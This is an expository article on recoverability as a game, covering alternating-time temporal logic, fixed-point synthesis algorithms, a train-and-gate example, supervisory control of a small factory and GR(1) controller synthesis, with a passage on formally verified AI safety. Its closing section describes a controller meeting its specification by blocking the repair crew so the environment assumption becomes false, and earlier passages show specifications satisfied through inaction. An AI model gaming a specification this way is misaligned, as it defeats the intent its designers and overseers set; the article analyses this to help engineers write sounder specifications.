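# Guaranteeing a way back against an opponent: recoverability as a game and as a controller-synthesis problem

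## What it means to be able to return when something works against you

Recoverability is a system's ability to get back to an acceptable state from wherever it has ended up. A robot vacuum cleaner that can reach its charging dock from every corner of a flat is recoverable, and so is a database that can restore its last consistent copy after a crash. The acceptable states make up the *home set*, and the *agent* is the part of the system that has to bring it back, such as the robot, the recovery software or a pilot. Computer scientists study recoverability in formal verification, where they prove statements about a mathematical model of a system. Control engineers deal with it when they design controllers for aircraft or factories.

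Whether an agent can return depends on its *environment*, which is everything it does not control, such as a door, a fault, a gust of wind or another agent. The vacuum cleaner can reach its dock if the doors stay open. If a door swings at random, the robot can still get there by waiting and trying again. If a toddler shuts every door just as the robot arrives, it may never get there, even though the flat, the dock and the robot are unchanged. A claim of recoverability must therefore include an assumption about how the environment behaves.

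Research on automated planning has names for these assumptions. It studies actions with several possible outcomes, where the planner picks the action and something else picks the outcome. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) gives the usual definitions. A *weak* plan reaches the goal under at least one selection of outcomes. A *strong cyclic* plan is certain to reach the goal if outcomes are fair, meaning that if the agent keeps taking the same action in the same state forever, every possible outcome keeps occurring. A *strong* plan reaches the goal whatever the outcomes. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) describes a strong plan as a winning strategy against an adversary and a strong cyclic plan as a winning strategy against nature. Planning against nature does not require exact probabilities. According to *Stochastic Fairness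 and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019), definitions of fairness with and without probabilities are interchangeable when the goal is to reach some set of states.

An engineer can model the wind as an adversary without supposing that it has intentions. Often the engineer knows only a bound, for example that gusts stay below 15 metres per second, and has no reliable probability distribution for the gusts within it. A strategy that succeeds against the worst sequence of gusts within the bound also succeeds against every other sequence within it. Past averages are even less reliable when the environment contains people or programs that react to the agent.

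Assuming an adversary is pessimistic. *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) gives the example of a robot trying to pick up objects that may keep slipping from its hand. No strong plan exists, because an adversary could make every attempt fail, but "try until it works" is a strong cyclic plan. Some planners therefore treat some actions as fair and others as adversarial, as *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) notes. The theory below covers the adversarial case, where the guarantee is strongest and hardest to get.

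### The game

A *state* is a full description of everything the model includes about the system at one moment. In each state, the agent and the environment have available *moves*, and their chosen moves together determine the next state. In a *turn-based* game, only one side has a choice in any state, while in a *concurrent* game both sides move at once. A *play* is the resulting infinite sequence of states.

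A *strategy* for the agent is a rule that gives its next move for every history of play. A *winning condition* is a set of plays, such as all those that visit the home set at least once. A strategy wins from a state if every play that starts there and follows the strategy is in the winning condition. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent has a winning strategy. *Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis (Full Version)* (2024) states these definitions compactly for turn-based games, and *Games on Graphs* (Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues, 2023) is a book-length account of the field.

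The word order in "there is a strategy such that every play" matters because it means the agent commits to a rule first. The environment may then make any moves allowed to it, including those a malicious opponent who knows the rule would choose.

Small changes in what the environment sees can also change what it can force. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), describe a process that controls a true-or-false variable *x* and an environment that controls another, *y*. In one version the environment chooses the new *y* without knowing the new *x*, and in the other it can let *y* depend on the new *x*. Both versions allow exactly the same sequences of states, but only in the second does the environment have a strategy to keep the two variables equal at all times. The possible sequences alone therefore don't determine what a player can force.

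In turn-based games of the kinds considered here, one side always has a winning strategy, so if the agent cannot guarantee its return home, the environment can prevent it. In concurrent games, it can happen that neither side has a winning strategy. Suppose both sides choose heads or tails at the same moment, and the agent gets home only if the choices match. Neither side has a strategy that guarantees the outcome it wants.

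### Four readings of "can always return"

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about plays. The symbol □ means "always" (at every moment from now on), and ◇ means "eventually" (now or at some later moment). The formula □◇home means that at every moment the play is at home or will be later, so it visits home infinitely often. The quantifiers ∀ ("on every play") and ∃ ("on some play") go in front of these symbols.

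Alur and his co-authors added another quantifier, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩, which means "agent *a* has a strategy to ensure, whatever the others do, that ...". In their alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), ∃ and ∀ are the extreme cases. ∃ is the case where all the players cooperate, and ∀ is the case where the agent controls none of them. With these symbols, "the system can always return home" can be written as four different properties.

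| Name | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative return | ∀□∃◇home | From every reachable state, some joint behaviour of agent and environment leads home |
| Forced return | ∀□⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇home | From every reachable state, the agent can force a return |
| Maintained ability to return | ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇home | The agent can act so that it never loses the power to force a return |
| Repeated return | ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□◇home | The agent can force infinitely many visits home |

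Suppose the agent is a hotel guest who wants to get back to the room. If the key is kept at the front desk, the guest has cooperative return, because some course of events leads back to the room from anywhere in the building, but it depends on a clerk who may refuse. If the door opens with a code that the guest cannot forget and the staff cannot change, the guest has forced return. An ordinary key in the guest's pocket gives a weaker guarantee, because the guest could lose it for good. A careful guest will keep the key, and therefore has maintained ability to return. Repeated return guarantees that the guest gets back into the room infinitely many times.

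Of the three game properties, only forced return covers the agent's own mistakes. Its opening ∀□ ranges over every reachable state, including those the agent would enter only by playing badly. Maintained ability and repeated return concern an agent that plays well.

The gap between cooperative and forced return appeared early in industrial verification. Alur and colleagues give the example of Gigamax, a multiprocessor whose memory protocol should never leave a processor permanently blocked from a memory cell. Engineers had checked the cooperative formula, under which each processor can always eventually read and write if the others cooperate. Alur and colleagues call this "collaborative possibility" and propose the ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ version, "adversarial possibility", as closer to the intent of the informal requirement.

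A logic that describes only single runs cannot express even cooperative return. Mike Gordon gives a short proof in lecture slides for the University of Cambridge. One machine starts in a state "off", where it may stay or switch to "on", after which it remains on. A second machine has only the state "off". Every run of the second machine is also a run of the first, so any statement that holds for all runs of the first holds for all runs of the second. But "it can always reach on" is true of the first machine and false of the second. The ability to return depends on the options open along a run, which the runs themselves do not record.

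### Which reading implies which

If the agent can force a visit home from every reachable state, it can force infinitely many visits. It first forces a visit, which takes finitely many steps, and then makes any move. The resulting state is also reachable, so the agent can force another visit from there and repeat the process.

An agent that follows a strategy forcing repeated returns can always return. If the strategy forces infinitely many visits home, then at every moment of play another visit lies ahead, whatever the environment does. The rest of the strategy therefore forces a return from the current state.

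Neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose an agent is at home and can either stay there or step into a dead end. It has repeated return because it can stay, but it lacks forced return because it can reach the dead end and could not get out.

A three-state example separates maintained ability from repeated return. In state *s*, the agent can either wait, and stay in *s*, or go home. From home the only move leads to a dead end, which it can never leave. In the hotel, this corresponds to a guest whose card opens the door only once and who must leave the room at ten in the morning. If the agent waits at *s* forever, it can still go home at every moment, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇home is true at *s*. Repeated return is false there because the agent can't return after it has gone home once, so every play visits home for at most one step.

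Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, discuss almost the same system, with access to a shared resource in place of home and "in the next step" in place of "eventually". They trace the oddity to the way ATL handles a ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ inside another ⟨⟨a⟩⟩. The agent can pick the strategy "wait for ever" for the outer one, then drop it when the inner one is evaluated and consider going home instead. They define a variant of the logic in which a chosen strategy binds for good, and their version of the formula fails in that variant. Maintained ability to return also fails at *s*. Under a binding strategy, the inner part can be true only if the strategy already in force leads home from every state it passes through, which is the condition for repeated return.

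The difference matters in practice because a controller, once switched on, is a binding strategy; Ågotnes and colleagues list controller synthesis among the fields that assume this. An engineer who specifies only that the machine must remain able to return may get one that idles at *s*. That can be the right design if a human operator is to decide when to call the machine home, but it is wrong if the machine is supposed to go home by itself.

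Forced return implies cooperative return, since the two sides can together bring about whatever the agent can force. Cooperative return neither implies the other two properties in the chain nor follows from them. A guest in the lobby whose key hangs at the desk has cooperative return but cannot force anything. At *s*, the agent has maintained ability but not cooperative return, because one careless trip puts it in a dead end from which it cannot return even with cooperation.

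### From the property to a controller

The same computation can check whether a system is recoverable, find the states from which it can recover, and build a controller that does the recovering. Alur and colleagues define model checking for ATL as computing the set of all states in which a formula holds. For ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇home, that set is the winning region of the game of reaching home. The agent can get home from its starting state exactly when that state is in the set, and forced return holds if the set contains every reachable state.

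The algorithm that finds the states from which the agent can force a return also produces the controller. It works backwards from home, adding a state when the agent has a move there that makes progress against every reply. Recording that move for each state gives a table that is a winning strategy. The agent needs no memory of the past to reach home, only this table. This assumes that the model is finite and that the agent always knows which state it is in. Repeated return falls outside plain ATL, because its formula puts □ and ◇ together behind a single ⟨⟨a⟩⟩, and belongs to a richer logic called ATL*. Game theorists call it a *Büchi objective*, as *Algorithms for Büchi Games* (2008) does, and solving it also yields a winning region and a strategy.

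AI safety researchers are interested in this machinery because it produces proofs, whereas testing can show only that no failure has been found yet. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which supplies a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification relative to the model. ARIA, a British research funding agency, backs a programme on these lines with £59 million. According to its *Funded projects* page, the programme seeks certificates that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification. Any of the four formulas could serve as that specification, but none means much until the world model lists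 what the opponent can do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours instead of a prediction, and requiring the verifier to check each one. In effect, this puts people on the environment's side of the game. If the model omits a move available to an attacker, the system may be unable to return even though the proof is correct. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, likewise describes formal verification as a complete guarantee given specified assumptions, and judged that the methods of the time could not yet give strong assurances about frontier AI systems. Errors in the model also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001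 and a thousand steps, that bound is about 37 per cent. It falls to zero for a property that begins with "always", because such a property has no last step.

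## A train and a gate controller: solving a small game completely

Alur and colleagues illustrate their logic with a game between a train, whose goal is to pass a gate at a railway crossing, and the gate's controller. The game has four states, few enough to solve by hand, and in each state only one player has a choice.

| State | Who moves | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| q0: outside the gate | train | stay outside (remain in q0) or request entry (go to q1) |
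| q1: request pending | controller | grant it (q2), deny it (q0) or delay (remain in q1) |
| q2: permission granted | train | enter (q3) or give up the permission (q0) |
| q3: in the gate | controller | keep the gate closed (remain in q3) or reopen it (q0) |

Home is q0, the state in which the train is outside the gate with nothing pending. Either player can be the agent. We can ask whether the controller, which is the signalling equipment, can always clear the crossing, or whether the train can always get back out without the controller's help.

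Cooperative return holds because each of the other three states has a move straight to q0. The controller can deny the request at q1 or reopen the gate at q3, and the train can give up its permission at q2.

### Working backwards from home

For an agent *a* and a set of states *S*, the *controllable predecessor* Pre(*a*, *S*) is the set of states from which *a* can force the next state into *S*. At least one move must lead into *S* if it is *a*'s turn, and every move must if it is the opponent's. In a concurrent game, where both choose at the same time, *a* needs a move that leads into *S* whatever the opponent chooses.

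To find every state from which *a* can force a visit home, start with W₀ = home and repeat the step

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∪ Pre(*a*, Wᵢ)

until no new state joins. A state that joins in round *i* is one from which *a* can be sure of getting home within *i* moves, counting the moves of both sides. On the train game the computation runs as follows.

| Round | Controller can force a return from | Train can force a return from |
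|---|---|---|
| 0 | q0 | q0 |
| 1 | q0, q1, q3 | q0, q2 |
| 2 | q0, q1, q2, q3 | q0, q2 |

For the controller, q1 and q3 join the set in the first round, since it can deny the request at q1 and reopen the gate at q3. At q2 the train moves, but both of its moves lead to states already in the set, so q2 joins in the second round. The controller can therefore bring the train home from any state in at most two moves.

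For the train, q2 joins first, because the train can give up its permission there. The computation then stops, because at q1 the controller can delay, which leads back to q1, a state not in the set, and at q3 the controller can keep the gate closed. Without the option to delay, q1 would have joined in round two, because a denial leads home directly and a grant leads to q2, from which the train can get home.

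Forced return thus holds for the controller but fails for the train, which can reach q1 with a single request and may then wait there for ever. *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2011) states that, in general, an agent outside its winning region has no move into it, and the opponent always has a move that stays out. In the train game, the computation finds these moves for the controller, "delay" at q1 and "keep closed" at q3, which together form a winning strategy against the train.

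The waiting train is like a blocked processor in the Gigamax example. If a component of the protocol could delay processor *a* for ever, as the controller can delay the train, the protocol might still satisfy the cooperative formula ∀□(∃◇read ∧ ∃◇write) but would fail the adversarial one, ∀□(⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇write). The adversarial formula also helps with large designs. Alur and colleagues point out that if a component by itself satisfies ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇φ, so does every larger system that contains it. This is not true of ∃◇φ, because the rest of the larger system may never make the moves needed to reach φ.

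### Checking nested formulas, and the problem of the idle train

An ATL formula combines propositions such as "home" using "not", "or" and the quantifier ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where *A* is a set of players acting together. Each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ is immediately followed by exactly one temporal operator: ○φ ("φ holds in the next state"), □φ, or φ₁ U φ₂ ("φ₁ holds until φ₂ does"). The abbreviation ◇φ stands for "true U φ". The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○φ is true exactly in the states of Pre(*a*, φ), where φ denotes the set of states that satisfy the formula φ.

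The model-checking algorithm works from the inside of a formula outwards. It computes the set of states that satisfy the innermost part, treats that set as a new proposition, and moves to the next layer. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008), in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, note that this is essentially the algorithm for CTL, an older logic that has only ∃ and ∀, except that Pre replaces the ordinary predecessors of a set.

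Maintained ability to return, ⟨⟨train⟩⟩□⟨⟨train⟩⟩◇home, is computed from the inside out. The table shows that the inner formula, ⟨⟨train⟩⟩◇home, holds in {q0, q2}. For the outer ⟨⟨train⟩⟩□, the algorithm starts with this set and discards any state from which the train cannot force the next state to be in the set. It discards neither state, because the train can stay at q0 and can give up its permission at q2. Maintained ability to return therefore holds at q0.

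The train stays recoverable only by never asking to use the crossing, because a request leads to q1 and entering leads to q3, and both lie outside the set. The controller can force a return from every state by denying every request, but then no train ever passes.

The algorithm is not at fault in either case, because the strategies satisfy the formula. The formula just doesn't require the train to travel. Nothing goes wrong at home, usually because nothing happens there, so a requirement to stay close to home rewards inaction. A recoverability specification should therefore also include a task, such as having the train pass the gate again and again.

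The task and the recoverability must be checked together, because separate checks may succeed with different strategies. Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, proves this for tasks measured by a long-run average, using an example with only one agent and three states. The agent first chooses between two states that it can never leave. In one, a desired property holds forever but the agent earns nothing, while in the other the agent earns one unit per step but the property fails. The agent can ensure either the property or an average of one, but no strategy ensures both.

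Najib's extension of ATL therefore attaches the required average to the quantifier, so that a single strategy must meet both requirements. In his main example, two warehouse robots carry oversized pallets together from a left or a right loading bay, and each bay feeds its own production line. If the robots choose different bays, or if other traffic blocks the aisle, they enter a recovery state, from which the next attempt is never blocked. A delivery earns 4 points for the line it serves, and each visit to the recovery state takes 1 point from each line.

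If traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can and the robots alternate between the bays, the game repeats a cycle of six states with two recoveries and one delivery to each line. Each line earns 4 − 2 = 2 points in six steps, an average of 1/3. Najib shows that the robots can guarantee this average to both lines and that no joint strategy can guarantee both of them more. Recoveries reduce the points earned from the work, but the robots cannot satisfy this specification by refusing to work. A fixed table from states to moves cannot guarantee that both lines are served for ever, but adding one bit of memory to record the last bay served is enough.

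### Returning again and again

The three properties that involve a game have compact definitions in terms of Pre. They use two symbols from fixed-point logic. The expression μX.f(X) denotes the smallest set X for which X = f(X). To compute it, start with the empty set and apply *f* until the set stops growing. The expression νX.f(X) denotes the largest such set, and the computation starts with all states and applies *f* until the set stops shrinking. Write R for the set from which the agent can force one visit home:

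R = μX.(home ∨ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○X)

The three properties are then as follows.

| Property | Fixed-point formula |
|---|---|
| Forced return | νY.(R ∧ ∀○Y) |
| Maintained ability to return | νY.(R ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○Y) |
| Repeated return | νY.μX.((home ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○Y) ∨ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○X) |

The formulas for forced return and maintained ability differ in one symbol. Forced return requires every possible next state to remain in the good set Y, while maintained ability requires only that the agent be able to keep the next state in Y. In both, R does not depend on Y, so it needs to be computed only once.

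In the formula for repeated return, Y appears inside the μ. A visit home counts only if the agent can go from there to a state in Y, from which it can force another visit that counts. Each time Y shrinks, some visits stop counting, and the inner computation has to start again.

In the earlier example of the single-use card, the agent can wait in state *s* or go home once and then end up in a dead end. The set R is {s, home}. For maintained ability, the algorithm discards home, because the next state is the dead end, and keeps *s*, where the agent can wait. For repeated return, the first pass also gives {s, home}. On the second pass, the visit home no longer counts because it leads out of that set, so the result is empty. The train game does not distinguish the two properties. Both hold for the train at q0 and q2, because a train that stays at q0 is home at every step.

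Repeated return is a Büchi game, and Chatterjee and Henzinger describe the classical algorithm for solving such games. The algorithm removes losing states in batches. It first finds the states from which the agent can force a visit to the target, and marks all others as lost. It then removes the lost states, along with any states from which the opponent can force the play into them. It repeats these steps on the remaining graph until there is nothing left to remove.

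Let the target be q3, so the train must pass the gate again and again. The train can force a visit to q3 only from q2 and from q3 itself, so q0 and q1 are lost. From q3 the controller can reopen the gate and send the train to q0, so q3 is lost too. Both of the train's moves from q2 then lead to lost states, and the algorithm removes all four states in its first pass. A train with permission can guarantee that it enters once, but never that it enters a second time.

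*Rabin Games Revisited* (Di Stasio and Vardi, 2026) describes a computation that shrinks the target instead. It keeps only the target states from which the agent can force the play back to the target, and repeats this until the target stops changing. In this game it drops q3 in the first round, again because the controller can refuse every further request after the gate reopens.

### What changes if the controller is fair

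The controller keeps the train from reaching home by delaying for ever or by never reopening the gate. Real, working signalling equipment does neither. A *fairness constraint*, which specifies certain moves of one player in certain states, can exclude such behaviour. The constraint is *enabled* whenever the play is in a state where one of these moves is available, and *taken* whenever the player makes one of them.

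*Weak fairness* rules out plays in which, from some point on, the constraint is always enabled but never taken. *Strong fairness* also rules out plays in which it is enabled infinitely often, perhaps with interruptions, but taken only finitely often.

Weak fairness is enough to guarantee the train's return. One constraint covers granting and denying at q1, and another covers reopening at q3. The first prevents the controller from delaying forever at q1, so it must eventually grant or deny the request. If it denies, the train is home, and if it grants, the train can give up its permission and go home from q2. The second constraint ensures that the train can leave q3. Every state is now in the train's winning region, so forced return holds again and the train can make requests without losing its ability to return.

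Entering the gate requires a stronger assumption. Alur and colleagues consider a fairness constraint on granting alone. Under weak fairness, the controller can still deny every request, so the play alternates between q0 and q1 forever. This play is weakly fair because granting is impossible at q0 and is therefore never continuously enabled. Strong fairness excludes the play, since the controller has infinitely many chances to grant a request and uses none of them. If granting is strongly fair and reopening is weakly fair, the train can use a simple strategy of always requesting and always entering when permitted. It then both passes the gate and comes home infinitely often, so the same strategy achieves the task and the return.

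Fairness gives the train a weaker guarantee than the controller has. The controller can bring the train home in at most two moves, but a train that relies on fairness has no deadline, because a fair controller may delay any finite number of times before it answers.

An observer also cannot establish that a controller is unfair. As Alur and colleagues note, every finite piece of play can continue in a way that is fair, so no log file, however long, contains a violation. If an engineer knows that the equipment answers within ten steps, it is better to put that into the model, with a counter that removes the option to delay when it reaches ten. The game then has more states, but the answer has a time limit, and the engineer can check a log to see whether the equipment keeps to it. Assumptions about the environment carry a further risk when the agent can make them false. That risk does not arise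 here, because the train cannot make the gate controller unfair, but it does for the factory controller in the next section.

### What the computation costs

Let *n* be the number of states, *m* the number of transitions and ℓ the length of the formula. A transition here is a state together with one move for each player, so the train game has *n* = 4 and *m* = 9. Alur and colleagues show that model checking for ATL takes time proportional to *m* · ℓ.

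Computing Pre as described above would be slower, because it goes through the whole graph in every round. The faster method looks only at transitions into states it has just added to the set. If the transition starts from a state where the agent moves, the algorithm adds that state at once. If it starts from a state where the opponent moves, the algorithm crosses off one of the opponent's ways to avoid the set, and adds the state when none remain. It processes each transition only once. For concurrent games, Alur and colleagues first split every step in two, so that the agent moves and the opponent replies. This doesn't disadvantage the agent, because it has to commit to its strategy first anyway.

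Other properties cost more.

| Problem | Cost |
|---|---|
| ATL, including forced return and maintained ability | *m* · ℓ |
| Repeated return (Büchi game) | *n* · *m* with the classical algorithm, *n*² with a newer one |
| ATL with *w* weak fairness constraints | *m*² · *w*³ · ℓ |
| ATL with strong fairness constraints | complete for polynomial space |
| ATL* | complete for doubly exponential time |

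Chatterjee and Henzinger found the *n*² algorithm for turn-based games. They also showed how to update the winning region without solving the whole game again when a designer adds or removes options for the agent. Each update takes time proportional to *n* on average.

The high worst-case complexity of ATL* comes from the length of the formula. The algorithm has to translate each combination of temporal operators behind a ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ into an automaton that may be doubly exponential in size. For formulas of bounded length, Alur and colleagues show that the running time is polynomial in the size of the game. Repeated return is one short formula of ATL*, so checking it takes only as much computation as solving a Büchi game. Najib's logic has the same worst case as ATL* when it tracks a single average.

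Strong fairness makes a game take more computation to solve because it gives the agent more ways to win. If only the opponent is under constraints, the agent wins a play by getting home or if the opponent plays unfairly, which means that some constraint was enabled infinitely often but taken only finitely often. Games whose winning conditions require one thing to happen infinitely often and another only finitely often are called *Rabin games*, and deciding who wins them is NP-complete. According to Di Stasio and Vardi, most known algorithms that solve these games directly have running times that grow with the factorial of the number of constraints. They revive a procedure that Michael Rabin published in 1972 and store its intermediate results, which removes the factorial but leaves a running time exponential in the number of states. These limits matter little when there are only one or two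 constraints, as at the gate.

These complexity results all assume that the players see the complete state. When several players with limited views have to cooperate, ATL model checking becomes undecidable. This difficulty comes up later, in the case of a robot that cannot tell which room it is in.

### Why "linear" can mislead

The running time *m* · ℓ is linear in the size of the game graph, but engineers usually write a program or a list of components instead, and the graph may be exponentially larger. Twenty independent crossings of the kind above need only forty true-or-false variables, two for each crossing, but their joint graph has 4²⁰ states, about 1.1 trillion. If all twenty crossings move at once, the graph has 9²⁰ transitions, about 12 billion billion, so even a linear-time algorithm is of little use on it.

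How hard the problem is depends on which part of the graph the description compresses. Laroussinie and colleagues consider models that list every state but describe the transitions with short formulas. If *k* players each have two moves, a single state has 2ᵏ combinations of moves. They prove that ATL model checking for these models is complete for the class Δ₃ᵖ, which lies above NP under the usual assumptions of complexity theory.

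In practice, the states are also compressed. In *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking*, van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge use a simplified version of the input language of MOCHA, a model checker for ATL. A model in this language consists of modules, each of which controls some true-or-false variables and has rules for when and how it may change them. For such models, ATL model checking is complete for exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the description. The paper calls the tractability result for explicit graphs "perhaps misleading".

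Tools such as MOCHA handle this by computing with formulas instead of lists of states. Two bits can encode the train game, with q0 as 00, q1 as 01, q2 as 10 and q3 as 11. The second bit then shows whose turn it is, and the train's winning region {q0, q2} is the formula "the second bit is 0". Pre also becomes an operation on formulas. On the agent's turn, some next state must satisfy the formula for S, and on the opponent's turn, every next state must. With twenty crossings, the set of states from which every train can get home by itself has 2²⁰ members, about a million, but its formula only requires twenty particular bits to be 0. The method works well when the sets computed along the way have short formulas. The result of van der Hoek and colleagues implies that for some models no such shortcut will help.

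## A factory whose machines break down: controllers that must leave a way back open

In the train game, each player chose its own moves. Many industrial controllers have less power, because they can stop a machine from starting but cannot make it finish or keep it from breaking down. Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham began in the 1980s, deals with such controllers. A standard example is the "small factory", which has two machines with a one-workpiece buffer between them.

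Villa and Zavatteri work through the factory example in full in *Class Notes on Supervisory Control*. Machine M1 takes a piece from an endless supply, processes it and puts it in a buffer. M2 takes the piece out and completes it. A machine that breaks down loses the piece it was working on and needs repair.

| Event | Effect on the machine | Can the controller prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| start | idle → working (for M2, this also empties the buffer) | yes |
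| finish | working → idle (for M1, this also fills the buffer) | no |
| break down | working → down | no |
| repair | down → idle | yes |

Control theorists call the factory the *plant* and its controller the *supervisor*. Events that the supervisor can prevent are *controllable*, and all others are *uncontrollable*. After each event, the supervisor decides which controllable events to allow next, but it cannot make an allowed event happen. Home is the state where both machines are idle and the buffer is empty.

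### Two conditions on a supervisor

A rule for the plant is *controllable* if it never forbids an uncontrollable event that could happen at that point. "The buffer must never overflow" is not controllable as it stands. If M1 is working while the buffer is full, no supervisor can stop it from finishing and overflowing the buffer, so the supervisor has to act earlier.

The other condition is that the system must be *nonblocking*. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), mark certain states and treat a sequence of events that ends in one of them as a completed task. A system is nonblocking if every sequence of events it can produce can be extended to a completed task. If home is the marked state, this is cooperative return, ∀□∃◇home, for the plant under its supervisor. Besides checking this property, the designer restricts the plant until it holds.

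A rule can be controllable and still block. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) gives the example of a rule that a machine must be dismantled when it breaks down after a certain number of repairs. A supervisor can enforce this rule because it can prevent both repairing and dismantling, but the rule blocks because there is no way back from a dismantled machine.

### Removing states until a supervisor is left

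The synthesis algorithm starts with every combination of machine and buffer states, here 3 × 3 × 2 = 18, and repeats two steps:

1. Remove each state from which an uncontrollable event breaks a rule or leads to a removed state.
2. Remove each state from which no path leads home.

The procedure stops when neither step removes anything. If the starting state has been removed, no supervisor exists. Otherwise the supervisor disables every controllable event that would break a rule or lead to a removed state.

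Step 1 treats the plant as an opponent and removes a state if even one bad event can occur there, while step 2 treats the plant as a partner and keeps a state if at least one path leads home from it.

Let WIF stand for "M1 working, M2 idle, buffer full", with D for "down" and E for "empty". In WIF, WWF and WDF, M1 may finish and make the buffer overflow, so step 1 removes these three states. No uncontrollable event leads into them from the other fifteen states, and each of those fifteen has a path home, so the algorithm stops. The supervisor must never start M1 while the buffer is full, nor M2 while it is empty. The factory can then reach only twelve states, because M1 can no longer be down while the buffer is full.

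This supervisor is also *maximally permissive*, meaning that it restricts the plant no more than the rules, controllability and nonblocking require (Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, 2020, *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors*). A supervisor that can also force certain events to happen, as in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024), can allow behaviours in the small factory that an ordinary supervisor must prohibit. For example, M1 can safely start while the buffer is full if the supervisor can make M2 empty the buffer in time.

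The two steps interact when rules conflict. Villa and Zavatteri include a rule that M2 must be repaired first if both machines are down. Suppose another department adds the opposite rule, that M1 must be repaired first. Starting from the twelve states above, the algorithm now removes four more.

| Pass | Removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DDE | each rule forbids one of the repairs, so no path leads home |
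| 2 | WDE, DWE | the working machine may break down, which leads to DDE |
| 3 | WWE | either machine may break down, which leads to WDE or DWE |

WDE and DWE both had a path home at first, so one pass is not enough. The factory can reach six of the eight remaining states, and at least one machine is idle in each of them, so the two machines never run at the same time. The supervisor still satisfies every rule and keeps a way home open. The algorithm does not report that the rules contradict each other, so the engineer may notice only that production has fallen.

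Goorden and colleagues find such places before synthesis by drawing a graph of which components' rules depend on which other components. If the rules have a certain simple form and the graph has no cycle, the rules already make up a correct supervisor and no synthesis is necessary. The two repair rules form a cycle, because repairing M1 depends on M2 and repairing M2 depends on M1. Synthesis is then necessary only for the components in that cycle. Limiting synthesis matters because the wrong algorithm ran out of memory on large infrastructure models. Goorden and colleagues also note that after thirty years of research, the theory had not gained wide industrial acceptance.

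### An open way back does not guarantee a return

Under the original supervisor, the factory can run forever without returning home, even though home is always reachable. For example, with a piece in the buffer and both machines idle, M2 starts, M1 starts, M1 finishes and M2 finishes, which returns the factory to the same state. Keeping home reachable is usually what the owner wants, since it means the line can be cleared when necessary.

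It is less suitable for a robot that has to recharge. Jiao, Zhang and Cai (2021), in *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior*, describe a robot that must inspect one zone repeatedly while avoiding a dangerous one. Under a supervisor produced by an established method, the robot can keep inspecting forever without passing a charging zone. They therefore require that the system never stops and that every infinite run visits marked states infinitely often. If the marked states are home, this requires the system to return home repeatedly.

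Nonblocking is also a poor guarantee against an opponent. Suppose that when M2 breaks down, its piece goes back into the buffer. If the buffer is full and both machines are idle, the factory can get home only if M2 finishes a piece. A saboteur who breaks M2 on every attempt can prevent that forever, even though the system is nonblocking. If M2 instead breaks down at random on one attempt in twenty, the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in ten trillion. Nonblocking is therefore suitable when nobody is causing the breakdowns to defeat the controller, as with ordinary wear and tear.

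### Assuming that the environment does its part

*Reactive synthesis* treats the environment as an adversary and computes a controller that satisfies a temporal-logic specification whatever the environment does. Some assumption about the environment is usually needed, though. For example, if an outside crew does the repairs, no controller can keep the factory running unless the crew keeps coming.

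A common format for such specifications is GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1":

(□◇A₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Aₘ) → (□◇G₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Gₙ)

The formula means that if the environment makes each Aᵢ true infinitely often, the agent makes each Gⱼ true infinitely often. A₁ could be "the crew is at the machines" and G₁ "the factory is at home". The format also allows rules that must hold at every step.

For one assumption A and one goal G, the agent's winning region is

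νZ.μY.νX.((G ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○Z) ∨ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○Y ∨ (¬A ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○X))

The first two parts, which cover being at the goal and forcing the play closer to it, are the same as for repeated return. The last part lets the agent wait while A is false, provided it keeps the play in states that are also in the winning region. If A becomes true, the agent can no longer wait and must be able to force progress. With several goals, the agent pursues them in a fixed order.

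GR(1) is popular because it can be solved efficiently. The number of Pre computations grows with the product of *n*², the number of assumptions and the number of goals, where *n* is the number of states. Synthesis for arbitrary formulas of linear temporal logic takes doubly exponential time.

### Winning by blocking the repair crew

The part of the formula that lets the controller wait for the crew also lets it meet its specification by blocking the crew. Suppose the controller also steers a transport robot, and the robot parks permanently in the only aisle that leads to the machines. The crew never arrives, and the machines stay broken. But the assumption that the crew arrives is now false, and an implication with a false left-hand side is true, so the controller has met its specification.

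A GR(1) assumption is about what actually happens, so the agent may be able to make it false. The fairness constraints in the train game did not have this weakness, because they concern only moves that a player has available.

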